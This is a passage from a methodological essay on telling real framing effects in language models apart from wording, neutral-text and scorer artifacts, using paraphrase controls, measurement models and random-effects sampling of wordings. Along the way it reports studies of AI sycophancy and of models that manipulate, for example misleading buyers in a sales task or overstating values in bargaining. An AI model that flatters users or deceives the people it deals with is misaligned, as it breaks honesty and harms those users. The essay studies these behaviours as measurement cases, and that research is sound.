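# Ruling Out Wording and Scoring Artifacts When Comparing Prompt Effects Across Language Models

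## Framing effects across models and three ways to explain them

A language model's answer depends on the question and on the rest of the prompt, the text that the model receives. To study how models behave, researchers deliberately change a prompt (a *prompt intervention*), run the old and new versions on one or more models, and compare the answers. Often the intervention is a *framing*, which changes how the prompt presents a situation but leaves the task the same. Each version is a *condition*, and the difference in an outcome between two conditions is a *contrast*. If many models show the same contrast, the natural explanation is that the framing changed a behavioural tendency they share, but the contrast can also come from the particular words in the prompt or from errors in scoring the responses.

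Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a puzzle in which everyone alive votes for option A or option B. A-voters always survive, and B-voters die only if they are the minority. The puzzle has two versions. The "instrumental" version describes what happens to the chooser ("If you choose option A, you will survive"). The "cooperative" version describes what happens to groups: if most people choose A, the B-voters die, and if most people choose B, everyone lives. The outcomes are the same in both versions except in an exact tie, which the cooperative version does not cover.

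Each model answered each version 20 times, each time in a fresh session, which gave 3,280 classified responses. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 responses (4.3%) under the instrumental prompt and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the cooperative prompt. All 11 families chose B more often under the cooperative prompt, but the size of the increase varied widely. Mistral's models went from 0 of 60 to 60 of 60, while DeepSeek's went from 15 of 60 to 21 of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.32). In an exploratory split, the share of B responses rose from 5.4% to 81.1% with the models' "thinking" off, and from 0.3% to 25.4% with it on.

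### What one pair of prompts leaves open

The two voting prompts differ in several ways that have little to do with self-interest or cooperation. Only the cooperative prompt includes "please", only the instrumental one opens with the announcement that every living human must choose, and the consequences come in a different order. Probably the most important difference is which consequences are explicit. The instrumental prompt states that option A is safe and leaves the reader to work out that a B majority saves everyone, while the cooperative prompt does the reverse. A model that gives more weight to explicit statements than to implied ones would produce a large contrast here even if it had no leaning towards self or group.

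A framing can be expressed by many different texts, or *wordings*, but Wang and Zhang used only one for each framing. Their data therefore cannot separate the effect of a framing from the effect of its wording. They list the dependence on these specific framings as a limitation and propose further phrasings as future work.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this *prompt confounding*, where the conditions differ in wording, syntax, language, length, system prompt or the position of information, as well as in what the researcher meant to vary. Lin's example is a study of culture that prompted simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. A difference between the groups could come from culture or from language, and separating the two requires testing each identity in each language. Lin's "dual-validity" framework joins two questions that research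 on people often treats separately: what a score means, and what caused it to change. Researchers often use a single language model output to answer both, reading it as a measure of some attribute of the model and as the effect of the prompt, so a flaw in the prompt undermines both readings. Lin argues that unless other wordings give the same result, the causal claim often has to be qualified with "under this exact wording".

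Keeping some features constant across the two conditions does not help much, because a model's bias for or against them can depend on the framing. The risky choice has the label B in both voting prompts, but a dislike of the letter B would cancel out of the contrast only if it were equally strong in both. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five factorial experiments on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 and found label and position biases that depended on how they framed the question.

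Some surface features will turn out not to matter. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, half the respondents read a near copy of the cooperative puzzle with red and blue buttons, and the other half read it with purple and yellow ones. The cooperative button got 64% in one group and 62% in the other. The colours therefore made little difference for people, but this result has no bearing on sentence order or on which consequences are stated explicitly.

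### Three explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that the models have a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and that the framing shifts it. In the voting study, this might be a willingness to take a personal risk for the group. The cooperative prompt would raise that willingness, which would change how the models vote. Anyone who concludes from the voting data that the cooperative prompt makes models more cooperative is relying on this explanation.

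The models may instead be reacting to particular words. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play a shared-resource game in which the amount to extract was already filled in, and varied the sentence about that amount. GPT-5.4 gave a pre-filled 26, a number with no strategic justification, a probability of 0.27 when the sentence ended "you can change it if you want" and 0.88 when it ended "you may keep it or choose another". Both sentences leave the model equally free to choose. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to a default is a property of the prompt and model together, and that no single prompt can establish it as a trait of the model.

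Finally, the fault may lie with the *scorer*, the rule, person or language model that turns a response into a number or label. A scorer that makes different mistakes in different conditions can create an apparent difference when behaviour did not change. Scoring rules disagree often enough to make this a concern. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports an audit of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users whatever the facts, in which 1,658 responses (18.78% of the total) received a passing verdict but still scored 3.0 or higher for sycophancy. A framing that moved responses into or out of that group would change the results under one rule but not the other.

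In the voting study, scorer error is unlikely to explain the overall result. Wang and Zhang matched exact answers first, then applied pattern rules, and used a language model only for ambiguous replies. They classified 98 responses to the instrumental prompt and 166 to the cooperative prompt as non-compliant. If the A and B labels are right, the worst case is that all 98 were votes for B and none of the 166 were. B's share under the instrumental prompt would then rise to 168 of 1,640, or 10.2%, and the contrast would still be 58.5 points. No comparable bound exists for the wording explanation.

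Researchers can distinguish the explanations by changing part of the experiment and checking the results again. In the table, an *item* is one question or scenario that researchers give the models.

| Source of the contrast | New wordings of the framing | New items | New scorer | New models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in a disposition | Same direction, though the size may vary | Appears on other items that reflect the disposition, most on those that reflect it strongly | Survives | Appears in models that have the disposition and respond to the framing |
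| Reaction to the words | May shrink, vanish or reverse | Patchy: appears where those words bear on the item | Survives | May well appear, since models learn from similar text |
| Scorer error that differs by condition | Persists if the new text draws out the same style of response | Persists where responses have that style | Changes or vanishes, unless the new scorer makes the same mistakes | May well appear, since models often answer in similar styles |

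Repeating the comparison on new models is the weakest of these tests, because a reaction to certain words or a scoring mistake can recur across models as readily as a disposition can. With 82 models and one pair of texts, Wang and Zhang have strong evidence that the contrast is widespread but little evidence about what it consists of. More wordings or other kinds of vote would add such evidence, but more models would not.

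### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers shows how the explanations differ. Three models, P, Q and R, each answer six items. In each item, a user states a false claim and asks whether it is right, for example, "I think antibiotics cure a cold. Is that right?" The neutral prompt contains only the claim and the question. In the framed prompt, the user adds a sentence about being anxious and wanting reassurance. Each model answers each item 100 times under each prompt, and an item's score is the share of responses that endorse the claim.

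The items resemble those in an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They added false beliefs to factual questions, with or without a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and counted wrong answers. They mainly studied models they had trained to sound warmer. These models' error rates were 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals' when the question included both a false belief and an emotion, and 6.8 points higher when it included neither.

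*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer counterpart to the two prompts. Its simulated users planned something rash, such as quitting a stable job to write full time with about 500 followers. The neutral and distressed users gave the same facts over the same number of turns. Endorsement of the plan rose from 18.6 on a 100-point scale for the neutral user to 31.5 for the distressed one, and the rise was significant in every model except Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six tested. When Shin and colleagues had a judge model from another company re-score everything, the effect was nearly the same, at 13.9 points compared with the original 12.9. They had also caught a more serious problem in the first round of data collection, where cut-off and empty responses had made two of the strongest models look unaffected by distress.

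A framing such as "anxious and wants reassurance" can be worded in many ways. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) includes two prefixes for fear, one written by a person ("I'm really worried about this medical situation") and one by GPT-4o ("I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here"). The GPT-4o version is much more intense and mentions a decision, so if models responded differently to the two, fear might not be the reason.

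### The measurement model

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a standard equation for how a disposition relates to scores on items:

$$y_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of respondent $i$ on item $j$. For now, a respondent is one model under one prompt. The disposition $\eta_i$ is a *latent variable*, which researchers infer from several observed scores because they can't observe it directly. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item's score responds to the latent variable. The *intercept* $\tau_j$ is the item's expected score when the latent variable is zero. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, including chance variation between runs.

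In the example, $\eta$ is the disposition to endorse a user's false claims. Its scale is arbitrary, so let model P be at zero under the neutral prompt, and let every item have an intercept of 0.20. P then endorses each claim 20% of the time. If the framing raises $\eta$ by one unit, an item with a loading of 0.25 goes from 20% to 45%. (A straight line cannot be exactly right for percentages, which stop at 0 and 100, but it will do in the middle of the range.)

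Each explanation has its own place in this scheme. A shift in the disposition changes $\eta$ by some amount $\Delta$, the *latent shift*, and each item then moves by its loading times $\Delta$. A reaction to the words leaves $\eta$ alone and changes the intercept of item $j$ by an amount $\delta_j$, which can differ freely from item to item. With both at work, the expected contrast on item $j$ is

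$$\lambda_j \Delta + \delta_j$$

Scorer error comes in later, between the response and the number. If the true endorsement rate is $t$, and the scorer misses a share $m$ of endorsements and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the other responses, the recorded rate is

$$t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

Suppose the scorer is perfect under the neutral prompt. Under the framed prompt, P's replies become sympathetic, and the scorer misclassifies a quarter of P's corrections as endorsements. P's true endorsement rate stays at 20%, but the recorded rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%.

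The next table shows the contrast on each item, in percentage points, under each explanation alone. The latent shift in the third column is one unit.

| False claim | Loading | Disposition shifts | Words change the intercepts | Scorer errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.10 | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 0.15 | +15 | 0 | +20 |
| People use a tenth of their brains | 0.20 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
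| Antibiotics cure a cold | 0.20 | +20 | +65 | +20 |
| A mole that does not hurt cannot be cancer | 0.25 | +25 | +65 | +20 |
| Cracking the knuckles causes arthritis | 0.30 | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| Average | 0.20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

The average effect is 20 points in every case, but the results for individual items distinguish them. In the wording column, P is responding to the request for reassurance. Endorsement jumps for the claims about antibiotics and the mole, where agreement is comforting, and falls for the claim about knuckles, where agreement is alarming. The three claims about geography and the brain don't involve anything a person would need reassurance about.

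Real data will be harder to interpret than this example. Even if the loadings are known, there are only six contrasts to determine seven unknowns, one latent shift and six intercept changes. If the intercept changes were proportional to the loadings, the wording column would be identical to the disposition column, and no analysis of these data could separate them. A researcher can separate them by assuming that the intercept of some item, called an *anchor item*, does not change, or can collect data with other wordings.

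The equation also rests on an assumption that a good statistical fit does not establish. Lin draws on a causal theory of validity by Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. Lin points out that a prompt such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" may raise agreement through associations between words in the training text, without anything resembling a drive to conform. The same objection applies to the sentence about anxiety and reassurance.

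### Two senses of "shared"

A researcher who reports that several models share a framing effect may mean only that the effect has the same direction in all of them. Supporting this claim requires contrasts from each model, more than one wording, and a validated scorer, but no latent variable. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of how assertive framing affects sycophancy around African-language content, provides this kind of evidence. The average effect was positive in all seven models and all three prompt families, though its size ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across the families.

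Even the direction of a framing effect can depend on how the neutral condition is worded. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to confirm a user's choice with a tag question ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and compared how often they agreed with how often they agreed when asked neutrally about the same choice. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the tagged version matched it, 81 models agreed significantly less with the tag and none agreed significantly more. When the prompt named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. Parikh classified the yes-or-no answers by exact match, so a lenient judge model cannot explain these results.

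The stronger claim is that the same latent variable changes in all the models. Suppose P's contrasts in the constructed example match the disposition column and Q's match the wording column. Both models rise by 20 points on average, so the effect has the same direction in both. But P has become more likely to endorse false claims in general, while Q has only become more likely to say comforting things about colds and moles.

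Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested risky choices in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. All six models chose a safe option less often, by 27 to 79 points, when the text described outcomes as losses instead of gains, although the gap varied across paraphrases. Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read extra information before choosing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still showed a gap, but it shrank to at most 3 points when one topic was excluded, a disease outbreak whose loss version mentions deaths. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini kept large gaps in both the original scenarios and the mirrored ones, which swapped gain and loss wording. All four models shifted in the same direction, but these data make it hard to argue that the shifts had the same cause.

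To defend the stronger claim for P, Q and R, a researcher has to show first that the six items measure the same disposition in all three models and under both prompts (*measurement invariance*), and then that the contrasts have the pattern a latent shift would produce. The psychometric tests are used to check these two conditions, and aren't needed to claim only that the contrasts share a direction.

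## Paraphrases and neutral text as controls

For researchers to claim that models share a direction of change or a latent variable, the contrast must come from the framing and not from one particular text. They can check this directly by rewording the prompts, replacing the framing with neutral text, or asking pairs of questions whose answers are logically linked.

### How the controls work

In the constructed example, the framed prompt adds a sentence about being anxious and wanting reassurance, and average endorsement of false claims rises from 20% to 40%. A *paraphrase control* expresses the same framing in a new sentence, such as "This has been worrying me and I'd love to hear that it's fine." The researcher reruns every item with the new sentence and recomputes the contrast.

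A *neutral-text control* replaces the anxious sentence with one of similar length that expresses no anxiety, such as "I was on the bus this morning when this question came up." If endorsement still rises, the model may be reacting to the presence of an extra sentence.

The table gives the average endorsement rate that each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Prompt | The framing matters | Only the original words matter | Any extra sentence matters |
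|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Framed, original wording | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Framed, paraphrased | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Neutral, with the bus sentence | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The measurement model makes clear what a paraphrase can remove. With wording $w$, the contrast on item $j$ is $\lambda_j \Delta + \delta_j(w)$, a latent shift plus a wording effect. If a second wording $w'$ conveys the framing equally strongly, the latent shift cancels when the researcher subtracts one contrast from the other:

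$$[\lambda_j \Delta + \delta_j(w)] - [\lambda_j \Delta + \delta_j(w')] = \delta_j(w) - \delta_j(w')$$

If the two wordings give contrasts of 20 and 5 points, at least one of them has a wording effect of 7.5 points or more. If both give 20 points, the wording effects are equal but could both be large. For example, any text about anxiety will probably contain some word for worry, so if a model has learned to follow such words with soothing replies, every paraphrase will produce the effect.

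Comparing against neutral text controls for the effects of length, position and interruption, but not for a reaction to the anxious words themselves, since the neutral sentence about the bus doesn't contain them.

A *minimal pair* is two versions of a prompt that differ in one small element whose logical effect is known. After the user's claim about antibiotics, the researcher could ask "Is that right?" in one version and "Is that wrong?" in the other. A coherent model that says yes to the first question 20% of the time should say yes to the second 80% of the time. Suppose the framing raises yes answers to the first question to 40%. If the framing makes the model endorse the claim more often, yes answers to the second should fall to 60%. If it instead turns a quarter of all "no" answers into "yes", they rise to 85%. Researchers can therefore use the pair to detect a bias towards one answer,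 but a model that reacts only to the word "reassurance" could still answer both questions consistently.

### Framing compared with paraphrase

Researchers use paraphrases for two purposes. They reword the baseline prompt to measure how often answers change when the framing stays the same, and they reword both the baseline and framed prompts to test whether the difference between them recurs. The second test is needed even when framing changes far more answers than paraphrasing does, because a single word in the framed prompt could be causing the effect.

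In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases as a baseline for the effects of framing. Their benchmark contains two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, which they framed in three ways. Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that a value such as security seems central. Temporal framing presents one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Vivid narration makes an option more concrete, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". They produced the paraphrases by back-translation, translating the text into another language and back. In every condition, the model's decision was the majority of ten sampled answers, and a flip was any change from its decision on the original prompt.

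On average, value-tinted narration flipped decisions 21.3 percentage points more often than paraphrase did. The gap was 8.6 points for temporal framing and about zero for vivid narration. In Llama 3.1 8B, vivid narration flipped 17.4% of decisions and paraphrase flipped 18.5%. Without the paraphrases, the vivid narration result would have looked like a moderate framing effect.

Paraphrase flip rates vary a lot, so they are not a fixed measure of background noise. On role conflicts, paraphrasing flipped 23.2% of Mistral 7B's decisions, while vivid narration flipped only 4.5%. The paraphrase flip rate presumably depends on how the paraphrases were made.

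The comparison is also asymmetric, because Hwang and colleagues aimed each framing against the option the model had originally chosen, for example by making the other option's consequences immediate, whereas the paraphrases weren't aimed at either option. Suppose a model prefers its original choice by 55% to 45%, and any change of text moves that preference by 20 points. A framing aimed against the choice always flips it, while a paraphrase that is equally likely to push either way flips it half the time. The framing therefore has twice the flip rate, even though both changes move the preference by the same amount.

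Flip rates for value-tinted narration were about twice those for paraphrase: 39.9% versus 18.0% for Llama, 36.3% versus 21.4% for Mistral, and 47.2% versus 21.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Much of that difference could arise just because the framing was directed against the model's original choice. But direction does not explain well why Llama had more than five times as many flips under the framing as under paraphrase when counting only flips in which the answer probabilities also moved substantially. Applying each framing in favour of the original choice as well would help to settle this, because a real framing effect should then make flips rarer.

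In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases both as a baseline and to repeat their comparison between writing contexts. They asked models six questions about pairs of countries, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no such context. For Llama 3.3 70B, they then reran the whole experiment after rewording the lines that set the context, for instance changing "writing" a Reddit post to "composing" one.

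Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places in a ranking of 15, while changing the context moved it by 1.03, about three times as far. However, the two averages cover different questions. The context figure covers only the four subjective questions, while the wording figure also includes democracy and life expectancy, where the rankings were more stable. If rewording had no effect on those two, its average on the subjective questions would be 0.54 places, and the ratio would be about 1.9. Context still clearly mattered more on the subjective questions alone, where 45.0% of tests on individual countries' ranks were significant for context and 11.7% for wording.

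The repeated contrast is better evidence. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts on every question and found significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons with the original wording and 31 of 60 with the new one. Part of the pattern also recurred: on the subjective questions, the vlog context gave the Global North an average lead of 0.67 places with the original wording and 1.00 with the new one, while every other context gave it a lead of at least 2.21 places with both wordings. But they tested only one alternative wording on one model, and replacing a verb with a near-synonym is a weak test.

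*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests five levels of framing, from a system prompt that prohibits manipulation to one that permits it. The main experiment used one wording for each level. In a pre-registered check, Zaman and colleagues wrote three independent paraphrases of each level for two of their six tasks: a bargaining game, where manipulation means overstating how much one values a resource, and a sales conversation, where it means misleading a buyer about a product. The slopes, which measure how steeply manipulation changes across the five levels, stayed within 20% of those in the main experiment.

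Whether 20% is small depends on the claim. The main claim here is about whether framing or the difficulty of succeeding without manipulation matters more in each kind of task. In bargaining, the average slope was 0.112 for framing and 0.034 for difficulty, so the framing slope would have to fall by about 70% to reverse the order. In sales, the slopes were 0.026 and 0.087, so the framing slope would have to more than triple. Changes of 20% would not reverse either order. However, framing was also the strongest factor in a public-goods game and an email-sorting task, and the paraphrase check didn't cover either one.

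### Neutral text can change answers too

Adding neutral text can itself have a large effect. In *Robust Is Salient*, Huynh (2026) gave seven small language models a task based on a board game, where the model picks a description from a short menu to help a listener identify a pair of concepts. Two framings each added three sentences about an adversary who knows the pair and wants the listener to choose a different one. The scoring involved no random sampling, so an unchanged prompt should always produce the same choice. Huynh reran the original prompts 3,500 times on this part of the task, and the choices never changed.

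Compared with that baseline of zero, both framings changed every model's choices, on 30 to 77 of the 108 items. But a single neutral sentence in the same place changed 14% to 37% of choices. Only three of the 14 combinations of model and framing showed clearly more change than the neutral sentence produced, by 11 to 16 percentage points. In the other eleven, Huynh could not distinguish the framing's effect from that of neutral text, though the effects may still have differed, because the study could not reliably detect gaps below about 15 points. Length might explain the larger effects in the three combinations, since each framing had three sentences and the control had one.

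Huynh also ran the framings on 142 separate items where the adversary makes no difference to the best choice, and choices still changed on 41 to 104 of them. Huynh declines to report any difference or ratio between the rates on these items and the main items. The two sets contain different items, selected by whether the adversary matters, and models may not be equally sensitive to irrelevant text on both. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, one framing changed choices on 71% of the main items and 73% of the others. Subtracting the second rate as background noise would make the adversary appear to have no effect, but the second set might be easier to disturb.

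Huynh subtracts the neutral sentence's rate from the framing's rate, because both come from the same 108 items. The difference is still not the share of changes that the framing's content caused. If neutral text changes 30 of 100 choices and a framing changes 40, the framing may have changed the same 30 and ten more, or a largely different set. The same caution applies to the 21.3-point gap that Hwang and colleagues report. A rate of change also leaves out the direction of the changes, which can often help separate a framing effect from general instability.

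In Huynh's study, the direction of the effect could not distinguish between the explanations either. On all 108 items, the best choice against an adversary was also the option that described the target best, so a model that took the adversary into account would pick the same option as one that ignored the listener altogether. Researchers can find such overlap before running any model by working out what each explanation predicts for each item.

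A prompt without the extra text is not neutral either. Trhlik and colleagues found that, without a stated context, models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other condition. All five models also favoured the Global North more in this condition than on average across contexts. With this condition as the baseline, every other context might have seemed to push models towards the Global South. Using several neutral texts makes the comparison depend less on any one of them, although how many are enough is a sampling question.

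### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

All of these comparisons assume that the new text means the same as the original. If it doesn't, a different answer may be correct. For example, the two prefixes for fear in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* differ in intensity, so a model's different responses to them may accurately reflect that difference.

This problem also affects framings. One of Hwang and colleagues' examples concerns sacrificing a child to stop a disaster. In the original, the disaster "might extinguish human civilization", and the sacrifice is certain to stop it. In the framed version, the disaster is "certain and absolute", and the sacrifice is the only way to prevent it. A person could reasonably find the sacrifice easier to justify in the framed version, yet this example received the maximum quality score, which includes preservation of the facts. Hwang and colleagues scored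 their texts with a language model, whose agreement with human raters was weaker on factual preservation (a correlation of 0.62) than on any other criterion.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, argue that different answers to two paraphrases aren't evidence of failure if the paraphrases might reasonably be read differently. They therefore use pairs for which they can specify the coherent answers in advance. They gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked each model whether it agreed with a proposal such as "They should override the refusal" or its negation, "They should not override the refusal". A coherent model that agrees with one must disagree with the other.

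To put the answers on one scale, Elkins and Chun count agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. If $P_f$ is the endorsement rate under version $f$, their Negation Sensitivity Index is

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

For the four small open-weight models, endorsement was 24% under "should" and 77% under "should not", so the index for this pair is 0.53. In their raw answers, these models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so on average the word "not" made almost no difference to how often they agreed.

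A model can have a high index without being inconsistent, because "They should" and "They should not" are *contraries*, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional can reject both. A model that held this view about every dilemma would score 0% under "should" and 100% under "should not", which gives the maximum index of 1.

Elkins and Chun reply that such views almost never appeared, because human coders found an explicit judgement that the action was permissible in only 1 of 198 responses. This weakens the objection, but a prompt that makes a model agree or disagree does little to elicit a statement that an action is optional. The coders also found that the two-way scale overcounts genuine endorsement by 38%, so Elkins and Chun treat the index as an upper bound on instability. The problem is avoidable where the question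 has a factual answer, because "Is that right?" and "Is that wrong?" are then closer to opposites.

Elkins and Chun also used the longer prompts "They should {goal} even if it means they must {action}" and "They should not {goal} if it means they must {action}". The small models' endorsement rate reached 100% with the negated version, which produced the study's headline swing of 76 points. Those prompts add a goal and a condition as well as a negation, so the larger swing cannot be attributed to the word "not".

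Probabilities can also be worded in equivalent pairs, since a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of not succeeding. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and asked seven models whether to go ahead. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, though it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. When the text mentioned the chance of failure, about 92% of the changes were from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no", whereas random instability would produce changes in both directions.

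Zhang and colleagues combined this pair with other controls. On 32 scenarios and three models, they replaced the fixed template with a conversational paraphrase and generated each answer three times. Answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed much more often than repeated answers to the same prompt did. Converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model answered cut answer changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is good evidence that the wording of the probability caused most of them. Their "neutral" wording was less useful because it still stated the chance of the favourable outcome, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary.

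Logically equivalent prompts can still suggest different things about the person asking. A user who mentions the chance of failure rather than the chance of success may be more worried about failing, and an adviser could take that as a reason for caution. So although the probability gives no reason for different advice, a difference could still come from a reasonable inference about the user.

### Recognition of a known experiment

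A model may also respond to a prompt because the prompt resembles an experiment described in its training data. Paraphrases and neutral text are weak controls for this, since a famous experiment can remain recognisable after both.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with classic psychology experiments. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants go along with them. Bose gave models a text version with scripted wrong answers from other agents. Some prompts named the Asch experiment, and others called it a routine group task. Bose also ran each version with strings of invented symbols in place of the lines.

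OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. It then conformed 83.3% of the time with the textbook content and 39.2% with the new content. Two Llama models almost never conformed in any of the four versions. A researcher who tested gpt-oss-120B only with prompts that named the experiment might have concluded that it was strongly disposed to conform.

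Those figures come from prompts that gave the model no personality. When the prompt described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time in the named textbook version but only 3.8% with the new content. A model recalling the original experiment would produce that pattern.

The label may work as an instruction, so its effect does not prove that the model recognized the experiment. A prompt that announces a conformity experiment suggests what a participant is supposed to do, and in some of its conforming answers gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length before giving the group's answer. Bose notes that the study did not try a wrong label. If calling some other task an Asch experiment made a model conform, the conformity would come from the label rather than from recognizing the task.

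Replacing familiar content with new content removes memorised answers, but it can also remove the knowledge that would let a model resist the framing. Bose also tested anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. On gpt-oss-120B, the effect was zero for real facts and almost total for invented quantities. The effect on invented quantities may not be a bias, since the anchor is the only information the model has about them.

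Recognition could matter in ordinary framing studies too. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, excluding the disease-outbreak topic nearly closed the gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The textbook gain-loss problem is also about a disease outbreak, so those models may have either recognised the problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. Testing them on an unfamiliar scenario that also involves deaths would help to separate the two explanations.

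## Treating wordings as a sample

Testing two or three paraphrases shows how models respond to those texts, but a claim about a framing also covers the many other texts that could express it. Generalizing from the tested texts to the rest is a sampling problem, which psychologists studied long before language models existed.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose a psychologist gives 200 people the same ten nouns and ten verbs to see which kind of word people remember better. If these nouns happen to be more vivid than these verbs, nearly everyone will remember the nouns better, and a test that accounts only for variation among people will give a tiny p-value. Repeating the study with the same words and another 200 people would give the same result, but the result might change with ten different nouns.

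In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the levels in the study, and *random* if those levels stand for others that the study could have used. The fallacy is to analyse the words as fixed and then draw a conclusion about words in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) think that this mistake caused many failed replications in psychology.

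Likewise, running a few wordings of a prompt many times supports a claim about those wordings only. That is enough to tell a company how its own system prompt affects a model, but not to establish how anxiety or cooperation affects language models in general.

### More runs or more wordings

How much each kind of repetition helps follows from a short derivation. Let a wording be a matched pair of prompts, one neutral and one framed, and let a run be one answer to each. The contrast on run $r$ of wording $w$ is

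$$d_{wr} = \theta + b_w + e_{wr}$$

Here $\theta$ is the framing's average effect over all the wordings a researcher would accept, $b_w$ is how far wording $w$ departs from that average, and $e_{wr}$ is chance variation between runs. The variance of $b_w$ between wordings is $\sigma_W^2$, and the variance of $e_{wr}$ between runs is $\sigma_R^2$.

Averaging $n$ runs of one wording divides the run variance by $n$, but all $n$ runs have the same $b_w$, so its variance stays whole. The average for one wording therefore has variance $\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_R^2/n$. Averaging over $P$ independently drawn wordings divides everything by $P$:

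$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{Pn}$$

The number of runs, $n$, appears only in the second term. However many runs a researcher adds, the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_W^2/P$.

In the constructed example, suppose the framing raises model P's endorsement of the antibiotics claim from 20% to 40% on average. Each answer is a yes or a no, so the run variance is about 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40, or 4,000 in squared percentage points. Suppose also that the effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, so $\sigma_W^2 = 100$.

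| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Wording term | Run term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Running the same three wordings ten times as often barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 600 runs over 20 wordings nearly halves it. A researcher who treated the 6,000 runs in the second row as independent would report a standard error of 0.8 points, about a seventh of the true figure.

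With more data, the usual confidence interval becomes less likely to contain the average over all possible wordings, because it narrows around the average for the tested ones. Messing (2026) showed this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using judge models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. The target was the average over 15 combinations of judge and prompt. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

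Statistical power has an upper limit for the same reason. Judd and colleagues show that when the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants may never bring the chance of detecting a real effect close to 100%. In the example, with three wordings and a true effect of 20 points, a t-test on the wording averages would detect the effect about 47% of the time, even with unlimited runs. With ten wordings, it would detect the effect over 99% of the time.

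### Three wordings in AfriSyCo

*AfriSyCo* has enough wordings to show the problem in real data. Seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. In 1,415 cases, drawn from 100 questions, the model's first answer was correct, and a follow-up in English then presented a wrong option as either a possible answer or the correct one. The study measured whether the model switched to that option.

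The experiment used three prompt families, each with its own neutral and assertive text.

| Family | Non-assertive text | Assertive text | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Candidate answer: X." | "Correct answer: X." | 42.5 |
| Sentence | "A possible answer is X." | "The correct answer is X." | 28.5 |
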